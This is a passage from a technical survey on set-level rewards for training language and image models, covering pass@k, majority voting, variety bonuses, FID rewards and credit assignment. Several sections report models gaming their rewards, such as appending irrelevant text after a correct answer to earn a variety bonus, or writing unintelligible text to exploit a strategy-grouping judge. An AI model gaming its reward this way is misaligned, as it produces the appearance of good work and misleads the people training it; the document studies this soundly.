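*Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) studies both pass@k and majority voting, which returns the most common answer. Suppose three attempts vote, each is right with probability p, and only one wrong answer is possible. The majority is then right with probability 3p² − 2p³, so the gradient is 6p(1−p) times the ordinary one, a factor of 1.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.54 at both p = 0.1 and p = 0.9. Training for the vote concentrates on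 problems where the vote is close, while pass@3 training concentrates on problems where success is rare. In the paper's training runs with Llama 3 8B on MATH, the reward for a four-way vote seemed to improve both the vote and the average answer.

The clearest results for pass@k came from competitive programming. Compared with ordinary rewards, training Llama 3.1 70B with pass@8 on the CodeContests benchmark lowered pass@1 on the test set from 26.2% to 20.6%, but raised pass@10 from 35.1% to 41.7% and pass@100 from 39.8% to 51.8%. The gain thus extended well beyond the eight attempts used in training. On the easier part of TACO, another programming benchmark, pass@1 barely fell, from 29.9% to 29.6%, while pass@100 rose from 38.2% to 48.9%.

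The benefit was much weaker on MATH. The 70B model already solved about 90% of the training problems within four attempts, so few groups gave any signal. With the 8B model, pass@4 training did slightly better on the training problems, but ordinary training also did well at pass@4 on the test set.

A model can also write a new answer instead of choosing one of the attempts. *SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to make several independent attempts, then read them and write a final answer. Only the final answer earns a reward. The trainer forms several groups from the attempts, has the model write several final answers from each group, and scores each group by the average reward of those answers. Each attempt gets credit based on the scores of the groups containing it.

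Unlike pass@k or majority voting, this reward can make a wrong attempt more likely. An attempt that finds the right method but makes an arithmetic error may help the model write a correct final answer more than an attempt that gives a correct result without explanation.

The experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and compared SPIRAL with GRPO at the same number of training tokens per problem. The researchers then tested several ways of using the trained models:

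- When the model repeatedly combined its own attempts, in groups of four, SPIRAL scored up to 13.5% higher than GRPO.
- SPIRAL also had better pass@k, with up to 11 times the efficiency by the researchers' measure, although they had not trained for pass@k directly.
- Under majority voting the two were about equal.
- With a single attempt of increasing length they were also about equal.

Training the model to combine attempts therefore helped when the model combined them at test time, but it helped little when the user only counted votes.

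### Can the user recognise a right answer?

One objection to pass@k training is that it suits only users who can tell which of the k answers is right. Programmers with good tests and mathematicians with a proof checker often can, but someone asking for medical advice usually can't.

The CodeContests results allow a rough test. Suppose that a user receives ten answers and, if any is right, recognises a right one with probability s. Otherwise the user picks at random. The chance of ending up with a right answer is then

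s × pass@10 + (1−s) × pass@1.

This is (26.2 + 8.9s)% with ordinary training and (20.6 + 21.1s)% with pass@8 training, so the pass@8 model is better once s exceeds about 0.46. The same calculation with 16 answers and the MATH results of Walder and Karkhanis gives thresholds of about 0.21 for Gemma and 0.33 for Llama. The pass@k model can therefore be better even for a user who doesn't always recognise right answers, but in all three cases it is worse for someone who has to take the first answer.

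The calculation assumes that s is the same for every problem and for both models. Recognizing a correct answer is probably harder on the difficult problems where pass@k training helps most, which would raise the threshold. If an automatic scorer is used, picking the highest-scoring answer also tends to select answers whose scores are too high.

Two results limit the objection. Lowering k late in training kept pass@1 at the level of ordinary training, so a user who takes one answer lost nothing. SPIRAL returns a single final answer, so its user doesn't have to choose. Both methods need a checker only during training.

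### Problems the model almost never solves

Evidence conflicts on whether pass@k training, which favours hard problems, helps most on the hardest ones. Walder and Karkhanis tested their method on easy puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. Even these puzzles were difficult for the small models in the study. Trained with k = 1, Gemma 2 9B reached a pass@1 of 2.0% and a pass@16 of 8.2% on held-out puzzles. Training with k = 8 greatly improved both, to 26.7% and 44.5%. Llama 3.1 8B improved by a similar amount.

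Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, found the opposite with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They selected maths problems that the model had failed to solve in all 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each. Raising k in training reduced the model's average reward and the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts. Standard training also fails to reach other problems. They report that the same model found a right answer to fewer than half the problems in DAPO-MATH-17K, a common training set, when given 32 attempts per problem of up to 16,000 tokens each.

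One of their two explanations is that pass@k training can't learn from a problem until the model answers it correctly. This agrees with the weights calculated above, which fall to zero as p does. If p is 0.001, a group of eight attempts contains a success less than 1% of the time, and making that success count eight times as much does little for the other 99% of groups.

They also argue that pass@k narrows the gap between right and wrong answers by giving wrong answers some reward. Whether this happens depends on how the trainer scales the rewards. In the example with one right answer in eight, raising k from 1 to 4 widens the gap from 0.125 to 0.29. If the trainer drops the factor k, so that a right answer gets 0.125 in both cases, the gap narrows to 0.07. A narrower gap would slow learning on rare successes, but a larger learning step could offset that.

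The first explanation may also account for much of the conflict with the ARC-AGI-1 results. If the models in that study sometimes solved a puzzle, pass@k training had successes to amplify. Over all of training, the k = 8 version of Gemma found at least one solution to 84% of the training puzzles, compared with 12% for the k = 1 version. The two studies also used different models, tasks and training set-ups, and neither included the other's test.

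Qu and colleagues got better results by changing what the model sampled. They gave it the opening of a human-written solution to each hard problem. From several possible openings, they chose the shortest that led to at least one success. They trained on an equal mixture of problems with and without these hints. The skills learned with hints carried over to the versions without them, and the model solved 10% more of the hard problems within 16 attempts than a model given standard training.

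## Rewarding variety and matching a target distribution

A second correct answer adds nothing to a pass@k reward, so a designer who wants several different good answers has to include variety in the reward.

### Adding variety or multiplying by it

The simplest way is to add a bonus. Each answer y then earns r(y) + λd(y), where r is the ordinary reward, d measures how much the answer differs from the others, and λ sets the weight of the bonus. Hamid and colleagues instead multiply a set's mean reward by its variety, and call the result a polychromic objective:

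f(y₁, …, yₙ) = (mean reward of the n answers) × d(y₁, …, yₙ).

Both factors lie between 0 and 1. The table compares the two rules for sets of four answers. Variety is the number of different approaches divided by four, and the sum uses λ = 0.5.

| Four answers | Mean reward | Variety | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong, one approach | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| All wrong, four approaches | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
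| One right, four approaches | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| All right, one approach | 1 | 0.25 | 1.125 | 0.25 |
| All right, four approaches | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

If all four answers are wrong, using more approaches raises the sum from 0.125 to 0.5 but leaves the product at zero. With λ = 2, the sum would score four different wrong answers above four right answers that share an approach, by 2 to 1.5. Variety can't raise the product unless some answers are right, and the product has no weight to tune.

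However, once a set contains one right answer, varying the wrong answers raises the product. In the table, one right answer and three different wrong ones score the same as four right answers that share an approach.

This is partly deliberate, because Orney and colleagues want a model to keep trying approaches that have not worked yet. They show that under the sum, a wrong answer becomes more likely only if its variety exceeds the average by more than p/λ, where p is the model's success rate on the problem. This is impossible when λ = 0.5 and p is above 0.5, because variety can't exceed 1. Under the product, a wrong answer can benefit from the right answers around it.

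Suppose a model writes eight answers to a problem. Seven are right and share an approach, and the eighth is wrong and uses another. Of the 70 possible sets of four, the 35 without the wrong answer score 1 × 0.25 = 0.25, and the 35 with it score 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. If the trainer credits each answer according to the scores of the sets that contain it, the wrong answer becomes more likely and the seven right ones slightly less likely.

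If all eight answers are wrong, every product is zero and the model learns nothing, whereas a bonus that was added instead of multiplied would still favour the unusual answers. The product therefore encourages exploration only on problems the model sometimes solves.

Other methods multiply a quality signal by a measure of diversity for each output separately. Orney and colleagues describe *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) as using the reward r × d, where r is quality and d is diversity, so a wrong answer earns nothing however unusual it is. *GARDO* (2025), a method for training image generators, multiplies each image's advantage by a measure of how isolated it is from other images. The paper's stated reason for multiplying is that an added bonus needs careful tuning to stop either signal from dominating.

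In the bug-report example, let variety be the number of different faults that the agent aims at, divided by ten. Aiming every report at the easy fault gives a product of 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, while aiming evenly at the five faults gives 0.26 on average. The best policy under the product aims about 44% of its reports at the easy fault and finds about 3.1 distinct faults, compared with one under item rewards and 3.5 under the even policy. It finds fewer than the even policy because the product still rewards repeated valid reports on the easy fault. If the designer can count distinct valid faults, that count is a better reward.

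### Polychromic rewards in grid worlds

Hamid and colleagues tested their objective in BabyAI and MiniGrid, simulated worlds of connected rooms in which an agent follows instructions such as fetching a ball. They used polychromic PPO, their adaptation of proximal policy optimization. At selected points in an episode, the agent makes eight attempts to continue, and the trainer forms sets of four from them. A set's variety is the fraction of its attempts that visit different combinations of rooms, or zero if all four visit the same rooms.

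The table shows success rates in percent over 50 layouts. The third column gives the best result among PPO and REINFORCE, each with and without a bonus for trying rarely used actions.

| Task | Before training | Best standard method | Polychromic PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goto | 34.2 | 73.4 | 80.2 |
| Pickup | 21.4 | 56.0 | 63.2 |
| Synthseq | 20.2 | 47.8 | 47.0 |
| Bosslevel | 20.6 | 38.8 | 45.2 |
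| Four Rooms | 70.4 | 92.6 | 92.4 |

In single-attempt success, Polychromic PPO was clearly better on three tasks and about equal on the other two, so rewarding variety did not reduce that success here. On the BabyAI tasks, PPO and REINFORCE levelled off at around 20 attempts, and with many attempts they solved fewer layouts than the untrained policy. Polychromic PPO kept improving until about 80 attempts. On Bosslevel, the researchers report a pass rate around 15% higher as the number of attempts grew to 160.

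The agents had trained on these same layouts, so the standard methods must have lost solutions that the original policy could find. Polychromic PPO also did better when the agent started in a different room, succeeding 60.6% of the time on Goto, compared with 41.3% for REINFORCE and 21.1% for PPO.

### Grouping answers by strategy

Two maths solutions can differ in every sentence and still use the same method, so a trainer can't measure their variety as simply as by listing rooms. In Poly-EPO, Orney and colleagues use a second language model as a judge:

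1. The model being trained writes eight answers to a problem.
2. The judge reads all eight and groups them by strategy. Two answers belong together only if they share both the overall approach and the technique used at each key step.
3. The trainer forms all 70 sets of four. It scores each set by its mean reward times the number of groups represented, divided by four.

The instructions tell the judge to disregard wording, tone and the final answer. For example, if one solver removes the absolute values from an equation by considering two cases and another does so by squaring both sides, these count as different strategies. Two solutions that both consider cases count as the same strategy, even if one contains an arithmetic error.

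The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 53,000 maths problems, with Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the judge. They compared Poly-EPO with GRPO and a version of GRPO that adds a variety bonus. The bonus uses the same groups and is larger for answers in smaller groups. Averaged over the eight answers, it equals the number of groups minus one, divided by seven. Both variety methods therefore reward the number of strategies, but the GRPO version adds it, while Poly-EPO multiplies by it.

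Poly-EPO improved pass@k by up to 20% on held-out maths benchmarks. The base model overtook GRPO at k as low as 32, both with and without an added bonus. During training, the number of successful strategies per problem fell after about 200 steps under plain GRPO, stayed roughly level under GRPO with the bonus, and rose under Poly-EPO.

The number of strategies is weak evidence by itself, because the judge that counted them also supplied the reward. Pass@k doesn't depend on the judge. A separate measurement, made without a judge, showed that Poly-EPO's answers to the same problem diverged earlier in their text than GRPO's. However, the GRPO baseline divided each answer's update by its length and Poly-EPO did not, so some of the gain may come from that difference.

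Another test used tasks with unlimited solutions, such as finding x and y that satisfy y = x² + 3x + 7. GRPO quickly settled on one successful strategy, while Poly-EPO found more than five times as many. However, the equation task counted each different pair of numbers as a new strategy, so a model could score well by changing x and repeating the same calculation.

### Crediting each answer for its difference

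*SetPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds λs to the ordinary GRPO advantage, where s is the answer's marginal contribution to the group's variety. A pretrained model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the trainer computes the similarity of each pair on a scale from 0 to 1. If m is an answer's average similarity to the others, its variety score is −log(1 + m). The group's variety D is the average of these scores, and s is D for the whole group minus D without that answer.

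In a group of four answers where three are identical and the fourth has zero similarity to them, the variety is −0.38. Removing the unusual answer lowers it to −0.69, so that answer contributes +0.31. Removing one of the identical answers raises it to −0.27, so each of those contributes −0.11. The calculation doesn't depend on which answers are right.

Pass@k training often lowered pass@1, but SetPO raised it. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on school-level maths problems with six answers per problem. SetPO averaged 52.8% pass@1 over six benchmarks, compared with 47.2% for GRPO. The variety reward may not account for all of this gain, because DAPO, a refined version of GRPO without a variety reward, reached 51.7%. Adding SetPO to DAPO gave 53.8%.

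The clearest evidence that SetPO increases useful variety comes from Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target and a program can check each solution. When trained with seven answers per problem, a 3-billion-parameter model found at least two different correct solutions to 351 puzzles under GRPO and 415 under SetPO. On those puzzles, the average number of different correct solutions rose from 2.3 with GRPO to 3.5 with SetPO. SetPO's lead in pass@k also widened as k increased.

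### Variety that is only superficial

A variety measure is a proxy, and an agent may find easy ways to raise it. In the grid worlds, for example, a pointless detour through another room would make an attempt count as different. Few studies have measured this kind of gaming.

The most direct experiment is by Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*. They added a variety bonus to the reward for maths answers, using two measures of variety. One is based on how little an answer's word sequences overlap with those of the other answers, and the other is the share of its formulas that appear in no other answer. They then compared four rules for paying the bonus:

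- When every answer could earn it, answers became much longer and test accuracy fell sharply.
- When only wrong answers could earn it, the same thing happened.
- When every answer could earn it but long answers incurred a penalty, the growth in length stopped but accuracy remained poor.
- When only right answers could earn it, the model avoided both problems.

GRPO's reward scaling helps explain the failures. If every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only because of the bonus. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so even a tiny bonus produces advantages of the usual size. On the hardest problems, the model is therefore trained to produce unusual text.

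With a large enough weight, the paper's bonus can make an unusual wrong answer outscore a right one. The paper claims to prove that the bonus can't change which policy is best, but such proofs rely on bonuses that cancel out over a whole answer. In the paper's own derivation, they add up to the discounted variety of the finished answer.

When the bonus was restricted to correct answers, capped and gradually reduced, the method's best version averaged 43.1% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 40.7% for a GRPO variant designed to encourage exploration. On AIME 2025 it reached a pass@32 of 50.0%, 6.7 points above a rival method that controls the randomness of token choices.

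A model can still exploit a variety bonus that is given only for correct answers. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) combined a right-or-wrong reward with a variety bonus on maths problems. Their model learned to give the correct answer first, which secured the reward, and then add random or irrelevant text to make its responses look different. Because the answers were correct, these responses would still have earned a bonus reserved for correct answers. The researchers switched to a reward model that judges the quality of the whole response, and they list the need for such a model as a limitation of their method.

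The same study shows that the formula for variety matters. When asked to recommend a city to visit, the model trained without a variety reward kept naming the same city. A model rewarded for the average distance between pairs of answers mostly named two cities.

A set with fewer different answers can have a higher average pairwise distance. Suppose each answer is an arrow of length 1, and the distance between two arrows is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. Four arrows at right angles to one another have an average pairwise distance of 1. Two arrows pointing one way and two pointing the opposite way have an average of 1.33, although they represent only two different answers.

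Chen and colleagues instead base the bonus on the determinant of the table of similarities between answers, which measures the squared volume that the arrows span. The determinant is 1 for the four arrows at right angles and 0 for the two opposite pairs. This version recommended the widest range of cities.

Their comparison on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, also shows that a method can produce more varied wording yet solve fewer problems. For one rival method, which favours answers to which the model assigns low probability, the share of four-word sequences that were distinct was 0.86, compared with 0.42 for the determinant method. But the rival method solved 80.4% of problems within ten attempts, compared with 91.2% for the determinant method and 87.9% for plain GRPO.

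A judge that groups answers by strategy is harder to fool with changes in wording, but it can still be fooled. During Poly-EPO training, Orney and colleagues saw the model sometimes guess the final answer without any working or write unintelligible text. They told the judge to put such answers in a separate group, which didn't count towards variety. They don't report how often this happened, and they warn that a model might still learn to exploit the judge.

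### Matching a distribution of images

All of these rewards increase with variety. A designer with many examples of the desired output can instead reward the right amount of variety by comparing the distribution of generated outputs with that of the examples. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) is a standard measure for this comparison in image generation.

To compute FID, a pretrained image-recognition network called Inception converts every real and generated image into a list of numerical features. For each of the two sets, the evaluator calculates the mean μ of the features and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Then

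FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2)).

Lower values are better, and the value is zero only when the means and covariances match exactly. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations.

Suppose the feature is −1 for half of the real photographs and +1 for the other half, so its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. A generator that always produces −1 has an FID of 1 + 1 = 2, as does one that always produces +1. An equal mixture of the two has an FID of 0. If FID were an average of fixed scores for single images, the mixture would also score 2, so FID gives a set reward by the test described earlier. FID also penalizes excessive variety, since an equal mixture of −2 and +2 has an FID of 1.

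Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, use negative FID as a training reward. Evaluators usually compute FID on 50,000 generated images, which is expensive to repeat at every training step, and one score for 50,000 images gives little information about any of them. The researchers' solution, called subset-replace, works as follows:

1. The model generates a reference set of 5,000 images, balanced across the categories it can draw.
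2. The trainer removes 50 of these at random, and the model generates 50 new images of the same categories to replace them.
3. The trainer computes the FID of the updated set against 5,000 real images. The negative of this number is the reward for all 50 new images.
4. The trainer repeats this with other groups of 50 and compares their rewards. Since the other 4,950 images mostly stay the same, differences in reward largely reflect the new ones.
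5. The trainer updates the model using only the top quarter of the new samples.
6. Every ten steps, the current model generates a fresh reference set.

The researchers applied this to SiT-XL/2, an image generator trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. For comparison, they trained the same generator with ImageReward, a model of human preferences that scores each image separately. The table's second metric, FD-DINOv2, uses the same kind of distance but takes its features from a different network.

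| Generator | FID | FD-DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 8.30 | 230.39 |
| Trained on the per-image reward | 34.26 | not reported |
| Trained on the distribution reward | 5.77 | 164.88 |

The per-image reward made the images much less varied and added strange rainbow patterns. But the FID comparison, 34.26 against 5.77, is biased towards the distribution reward, because FID was both that model's training reward and the evaluation metric. The improvement of about 28% on FD-DINOv2 is better evidence because it shows that the model did not simply exploit quirks of the Inception features.

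That metric still compares only means and covariances, so a model can score well by matching those while getting the rest of the distribution wrong. In the single-feature example, a generator whose images follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 would have an FID of 0, even though most of its images would resemble neither kind of photograph. Li and colleagues also report kernel inception distance, which fell from 0.0043 to 0.0020. It compares more than means and covariances but uses the Inception features. Together, the two checks make a narrow exploit of FID less likely.

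The evidence on variety is mixed. Recall, which estimates how much of the range of real images the generator can produce, fell by 3.5%, while coverage, a related measure, rose by 2.9%. The FID of 5.77 was the best reached in training, at step 450, and it had risen to 6.04 by step 500.

The gains also depended on the sampling procedure. Training required one that adds random noise at each step, and the gains almost disappeared with the faster deterministic procedure that people normally use. The researchers therefore tried using the distribution reward only to choose how to average eight saved versions of a model, without changing the generator's training. This worked with deterministic sampling but brought smaller gains, reducing FID from 3.74 to 3.52 for one model and from 2.57 to 2.52 for another.

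Subset-replace also relies on category labels to keep the reference set balanced, and Li and colleagues have not yet extended it to generators that accept any text description. More fundamentally, a distribution reward needs a large collection of examples already in the proportions the designer wants. ImageNet is such a collection for photographs, but the designer of the bug-finding agent has none, because the faults in a new program are still unknown.

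## Turning a set's score into a signal for each item

A designer who uses a set reward must also decide how to turn the set's score into a signal for each item. The trainer can give every item the whole score, as subset-replace did for its 50 new images, or compute a separate signal for each one. Some methods of assigning these signals change only how noisy training is, while others also change which policy is best.

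### Giving every item the whole score

Let f be the score of a set of n items that the policy samples independently. The probability of the set is the product of the items' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the policy gradient becomes

∇(average f) = the average of f(y₁, …, yₙ) × [∇log π(y₁) + … + ∇log π(yₙ)].

The set's score, f, multiplies every item's update. The resulting gradient estimate is unbiased, so over many sets the updates average out to the true gradient of the average set score. But each item's signal also depends on which other items happened to be sampled with it, and this noise cancels only over a great many sets.

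Suppose the bug-finding agent earns one point per distinct fault and starts by aiming evenly at the five faults. A batch of ten reports then finds 3.48 faults on average. The sample batch found three, so if the average is the baseline, every report in it gets a signal of −0.48. Training therefore makes the only report of the third fault less likely, even though the batch would have scored lower without it.

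The useful signal here is very small. Switching one report from the easy fault to a harder one adds only 0.05 distinct faults to the batch on average. The score's standard deviation between batches is about 17 times as large, at about 0.88, mostly because the faults in the other nine reports vary.

When k samples share one score, the gradient estimate gets noisier as k grows. Tang and colleagues note that its variance grows in proportion to k, whereas with ordinary item rewards it falls in proportion to 1/k as the trainer averages over more samples.

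### Leaving one item out

The trainer can remove much of this noise without changing the objective. As with ordinary rewards, subtracting a baseline from an item's signal leaves the expected gradient unchanged if the baseline doesn't depend on that item. Because the policy samples the items independently, the baseline can depend on the other items and can differ from one item to the next. Tang and colleagues use the score that the set would have had without the item:

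Aᵢ = f(all n items) − f(all items except i).

This is the item's marginal contribution, which researchers call a difference reward when the items are the actions of separate agents.

In the bug-report example, a report's marginal contribution is 1 if it is the only valid report of its fault, and 0 otherwise. Under the even policy, it is 1 with probability 0.18. Much of the randomness in a language model's update comes from wording that doesn't affect the score, and the variance from this source is proportional to the mean square of the signal. The mean square is 0.18 for the marginal contribution and 0.77 for the shared score minus its average, so using the marginal contribution removes about three quarters of this variance.

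A report aimed at a harder fault still contributes 0.05 more on average than one aimed at the easy fault (0.19 compared with 0.14). Training therefore shifts the agent slightly towards the harder faults, whereas item rewards pushed it towards the easy one.

The disadvantage is that most signals are zero. Under pass@k, a right answer gets credit only if it is the only right answer in its group. If the model solves a problem one time in eight, a group of eight answers contains exactly one right answer 39% of the time. If the model solves the problem half the time, this falls to 3%. Under majority voting, an answer gets credit only if removing it could change the winner.

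Walder and Karkhanis get a denser signal by averaging over smaller sets. If two of eight answers are right, neither adds to the score of the full group, because the group would succeed without it. But each right answer belongs to 35 of the 70 possible sets of four and is the only right answer in 20 of them, so its average contribution to those 35 sets is 20/35, or about 0.57.

They compared their method at k = 8 with that of Tang and colleagues on the MATH benchmark. Their method's pass@16 was 3.6 points higher for Gemma 2 9B and 3.3 points higher for Llama 3.1 8B, and its pass@1 was slightly higher for both models. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because the method of Tang and colleagues always sets k to the number of samples and so optimizes a different target. Thrampoulidis and colleagues derive another unbiased leave-one-out estimate for pass@k, which uses the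 other samples to estimate how often k−1 attempts would all fail.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean from every signal, and that mean includes the other items' marginal contributions, which depend on item i. Tang and colleagues prove that subtracting the mean marginal contribution changes the objective to the average score of a set with one item fewer. Training for pass@2 therefore becomes ordinary training for pass@1. For ten bug reports the change hardly matters, because the agent would be learning to find as many distinct faults as possible with nine reports.

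### Does the signal have to be shared?

Hamid and colleagues treat a signal shared by every item in the set as the defining feature of set reinforcement learning, and contrast it with the individual credit that Tang and colleagues assign. In the Poly-EPO paper, Orney and colleagues also require a shared signal and say that this rules out leave-one-out estimators. They want a promising but unsuccessful attempt to benefit from the successful attempts in its set.

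But Poly-EPO itself gives each answer a separate signal. Each answer's signal, which the paper calls its marginal set advantage, is the average score of the sets that contain it minus the average score of all the sets. If the trainer uses every possible set of n from N sampled answers, a fraction n/N of the sets contain any given answer, so the signal equals

(1 − n/N) × (average score of sets with the answer − average score of sets without it).

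With eight answers and sets of four, this is half the difference between the two averages. The scores of the sets without the answer do not depend on it, so they act as a leave-one-out baseline. Takashiro and colleagues use the same comparison for pass@k, apart from the constant factor.

Poly-EPO also breaks the framework's rule that the baseline must not depend on the sampled answers, because its baseline is the average score of sets made from those answers. This does no harm because the estimate remains unbiased apart from a constant factor, which Hamid and colleagues calculate in their *Set Reinforcement Learning* note. When the trainer adds up the advantages of all the sets containing an answer, the factor is the number of sets that don't contain it, here 35 of the 70.

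The methods still differ in what they compare a set with. Tang and colleagues remove the item and leave its place empty, while Poly-EPO in effect fills the place with another sample. For pass@8 on a problem that the model solves 10% of the time, the average signals are:

| Method | Right answer | Wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | +0.48 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Poly-EPO's signal | +0.43 | −0.05 | 0.48 |

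The two rows differ by a constant of about 0.05, the value of having one more attempt. Adding a constant to every item's signal doesn't change the expected gradient, so both methods favour the same policy and differ only in how they estimate the gradient.

An unsuccessful attempt can also benefit from the other attempts in its set without sharing a signal with them. In the earlier polychromic example, the unusual wrong answer raised the average score of its sets, so it gets a positive signal of its own. That benefit comes from how the objective scores sets.

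### Two valid reports of the same fault

Suppose a batch contains two valid reports of the same fault and no other valid reports. The batch earns one point, and it would still earn one point if only one of them were removed. Each report's marginal contribution is therefore zero, although together they earned the whole score.

For training, zero is the right answer, since either report could have aimed at a different fault at no cost. But it is a strange way to divide a point between two reports that earned it. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of a cooperative game, always divides the whole score. Imagine adding the items to the set one at a time in random order, and crediting each with the increase in the score when it arrives. An item's Shapley share is its average credit over all possible orders:

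φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)],

summed over every group S of the other items, where |S| is the number of items in S and an empty set scores zero.

When two valid reports describe the same fault, whichever comes first gets the point, so each has a share of one half. With three such reports, each has a share of one third. The table shows the results of the three rules for the sample batch of ten reports, which found three distinct faults.

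| Report | Shared score | Marginal contribution | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of six valid reports of the easy fault | 3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Valid report of the second fault | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Invalid report of the second fault | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Valid report of the third fault | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Invalid report of the fourth fault | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley shares add up to 3, the batch's score, while the marginal contributions add up to 2.

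*ShapE-GRPO* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley shares to train models that list several suggestions in one response. The response's score is that of its best suggestion. If three suggestions are worth 5, 4 and 3, all three split the first 3 points, the best two split the next point, and the best gets the last point. The shares are 2.5, 1.5 and 1. This calculation is quick, whereas the general formula goes through every possible subset of suggestions. The trainer multiplies each share by the number of suggestions to keep the rewards on their usual scale, then applies the result to that suggestion's tokens. Any reasoning around the list gets the response's full score.

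They trained Qwen3-8B on four tasks. For comparison, they trained it with a shared score and with a rule that rewards only the best suggestion. A language model graded the summaries from 0 to 1. The programming score is the share of problems with at least one working solution, and the film scores are viewers' ratings out of five.

| Task | Before training | Shared score | Best suggestion only | Shapley shares |
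|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of scientific papers | 0.654 | 0.658 | 0.642 | 0.672 |
| Data-science programming | 0.398 | 0.465 | 0.418 | 0.510 |
| Films, with viewing history | 2.872 | 3.710 | 3.550 | 4.141 |
| Films, without viewing history | 3.395 | 3.627 | 2.497 | 3.821 |

Shapley shares did best on all four tasks. On films with viewing history, training with them levelled off after about 160 steps, compared with 240 for the shared score. Rewarding only the best suggestion did worse than the shared score every time, so individual credit isn't always an improvement. The main comparison left out marginal contributions, so it doesn't show whether Shapley shares work better than they do.

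Ai and colleagues argue that their method adds no bias, but their proof shows only that the advantages in a response sum to the same total as before, provided the suggestions are equally long. The policy gradient multiplies each token's advantage by the gradient of that token's log-probability, which differs between tokens, so moving credit from one suggestion to another can change the expected gradient even if the total stays the same.

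In the bug-report example, a report aimed at the easy fault has an average Shapley share of 0.44 under the even policy, and one aimed at a harder fault has 0.33. Shapley shares therefore push the agent towards the easy fault, while marginal contributions, which follow the true gradient of the batch score, push it towards the harder faults.

For independent samples, training on Shapley shares maximizes a weighted sum of the average scores for sets of each size from 1 to n. The average for size m has weight 1/m, so small sets count most, and the score of a set of size 1 is just an item reward. This weighting can lower the batch score only slightly. Here, the best policy under Shapley shares aims 28% of reports at the easy fault and finds 3.40 distinct faults, compared with 17% and 3.49 for the best policy under the batch score.

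Suggestions in a single response are not independent. The model generates each suggestion conditioned on the earlier ones, so removing the first from the list doesn't remove its influence on the rest. The argument that leave-one-out signals are unbiased therefore doesn't hold. A shared score for the whole response is still unbiased, because the response is a single sample from the policy.

### Learning to sample from a stated distribution

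Credit for each item matters especially when no single output can be right or wrong. For example, no single coin flip can be a mistake, but a thousand flips can show that the coin is biased. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, trained a language model on this kind of task, in which the model makes one random draw from the probability distribution described in each prompt.

The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, can usually name such distributions and state their parameters, but it samples from them badly. When prompted with a coin that lands on heads with probability 0.005, it gave heads a probability of 0.678. The error measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the target probabilities. It ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap.

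GRPO seems well suited to the task because it already samples a group of answers to each prompt. But it learns nothing when every answer in a group gets the same reward. This happens with the obvious method, which compares the group's frequencies with the target and gives every answer the resulting score. In a ten-step pilot run, the gradient was zero at every step.

To get a usable signal from shared scores, the researchers sampled 256 answers to a prompt and split them into four subgroups of 64. Every answer received its subgroup's score minus the average score of the four subgroups. They compared this with a signal for each answer, which they call the witness advantage:

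Aᵢ = 2 × (target probability of answer i − its frequency among the other answers).

The name comes from statistics, where a witness function shows which outcomes one distribution produces more often than another.

For example, suppose a group has six answers: a, a, a, b, c and one invalid response. The target probabilities are 0.5 for a, 0.3 for b and 0.2 for c. For each a, two of the other five answers (a fraction of 0.4) are also a, so the advantage is 2 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.2. For b it is 2 × (0.3 − 0) = 0.6, for c it is 0.4, and for the invalid response it is 0. GRPO then subtracts the mean of about 0.27, which leaves b and c with positive advantages and the rest with negative ones.

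Leaving the answer out of its own frequency matters. The other answers are independent of it, so their frequency equals the model's true probability π(x) on average. An answer x therefore has an average advantage of 2(q(x) − π(x)), where q(x) is the target probability, and training follows the gradient that reduces the squared distance

Σ (π(x) − q(x))², summed over all possible answers.

The witness advantage is closely related to a marginal contribution. The trainer can use the group to estimate the squared distance by counting how often pairs of answers match. Deleting every term that involves a given answer changes this estimate by the answer's witness advantage divided by the group size.

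Here too, subtracting the group mean adds a slight bias towards concentrating on fewer answers. For groups of 64, this bias moves the best policy at most 0.016 from the target in total variation.

The researchers also tested a sign-only version, which records whether an answer is too rare or too common but not by how much. They trained on 80 distributions from five families, including the Zipf family, in which a few outcomes are common and a great many are rare. On the 64 distributions from the other four families, the median error after 600 steps was 0.132 with the witness advantage and 0.151 with the sign-only version. With subgroup scores it was 0.55, the same as before training.

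The next table gives the median error for each family, after subtracting the error that a perfect sampler would show by chance in 500 draws.

| Family | Before training | Subgroup scores | Sign only | Witness advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased coin | 0.361 | 0.440 | 0.021 | 0.034 |
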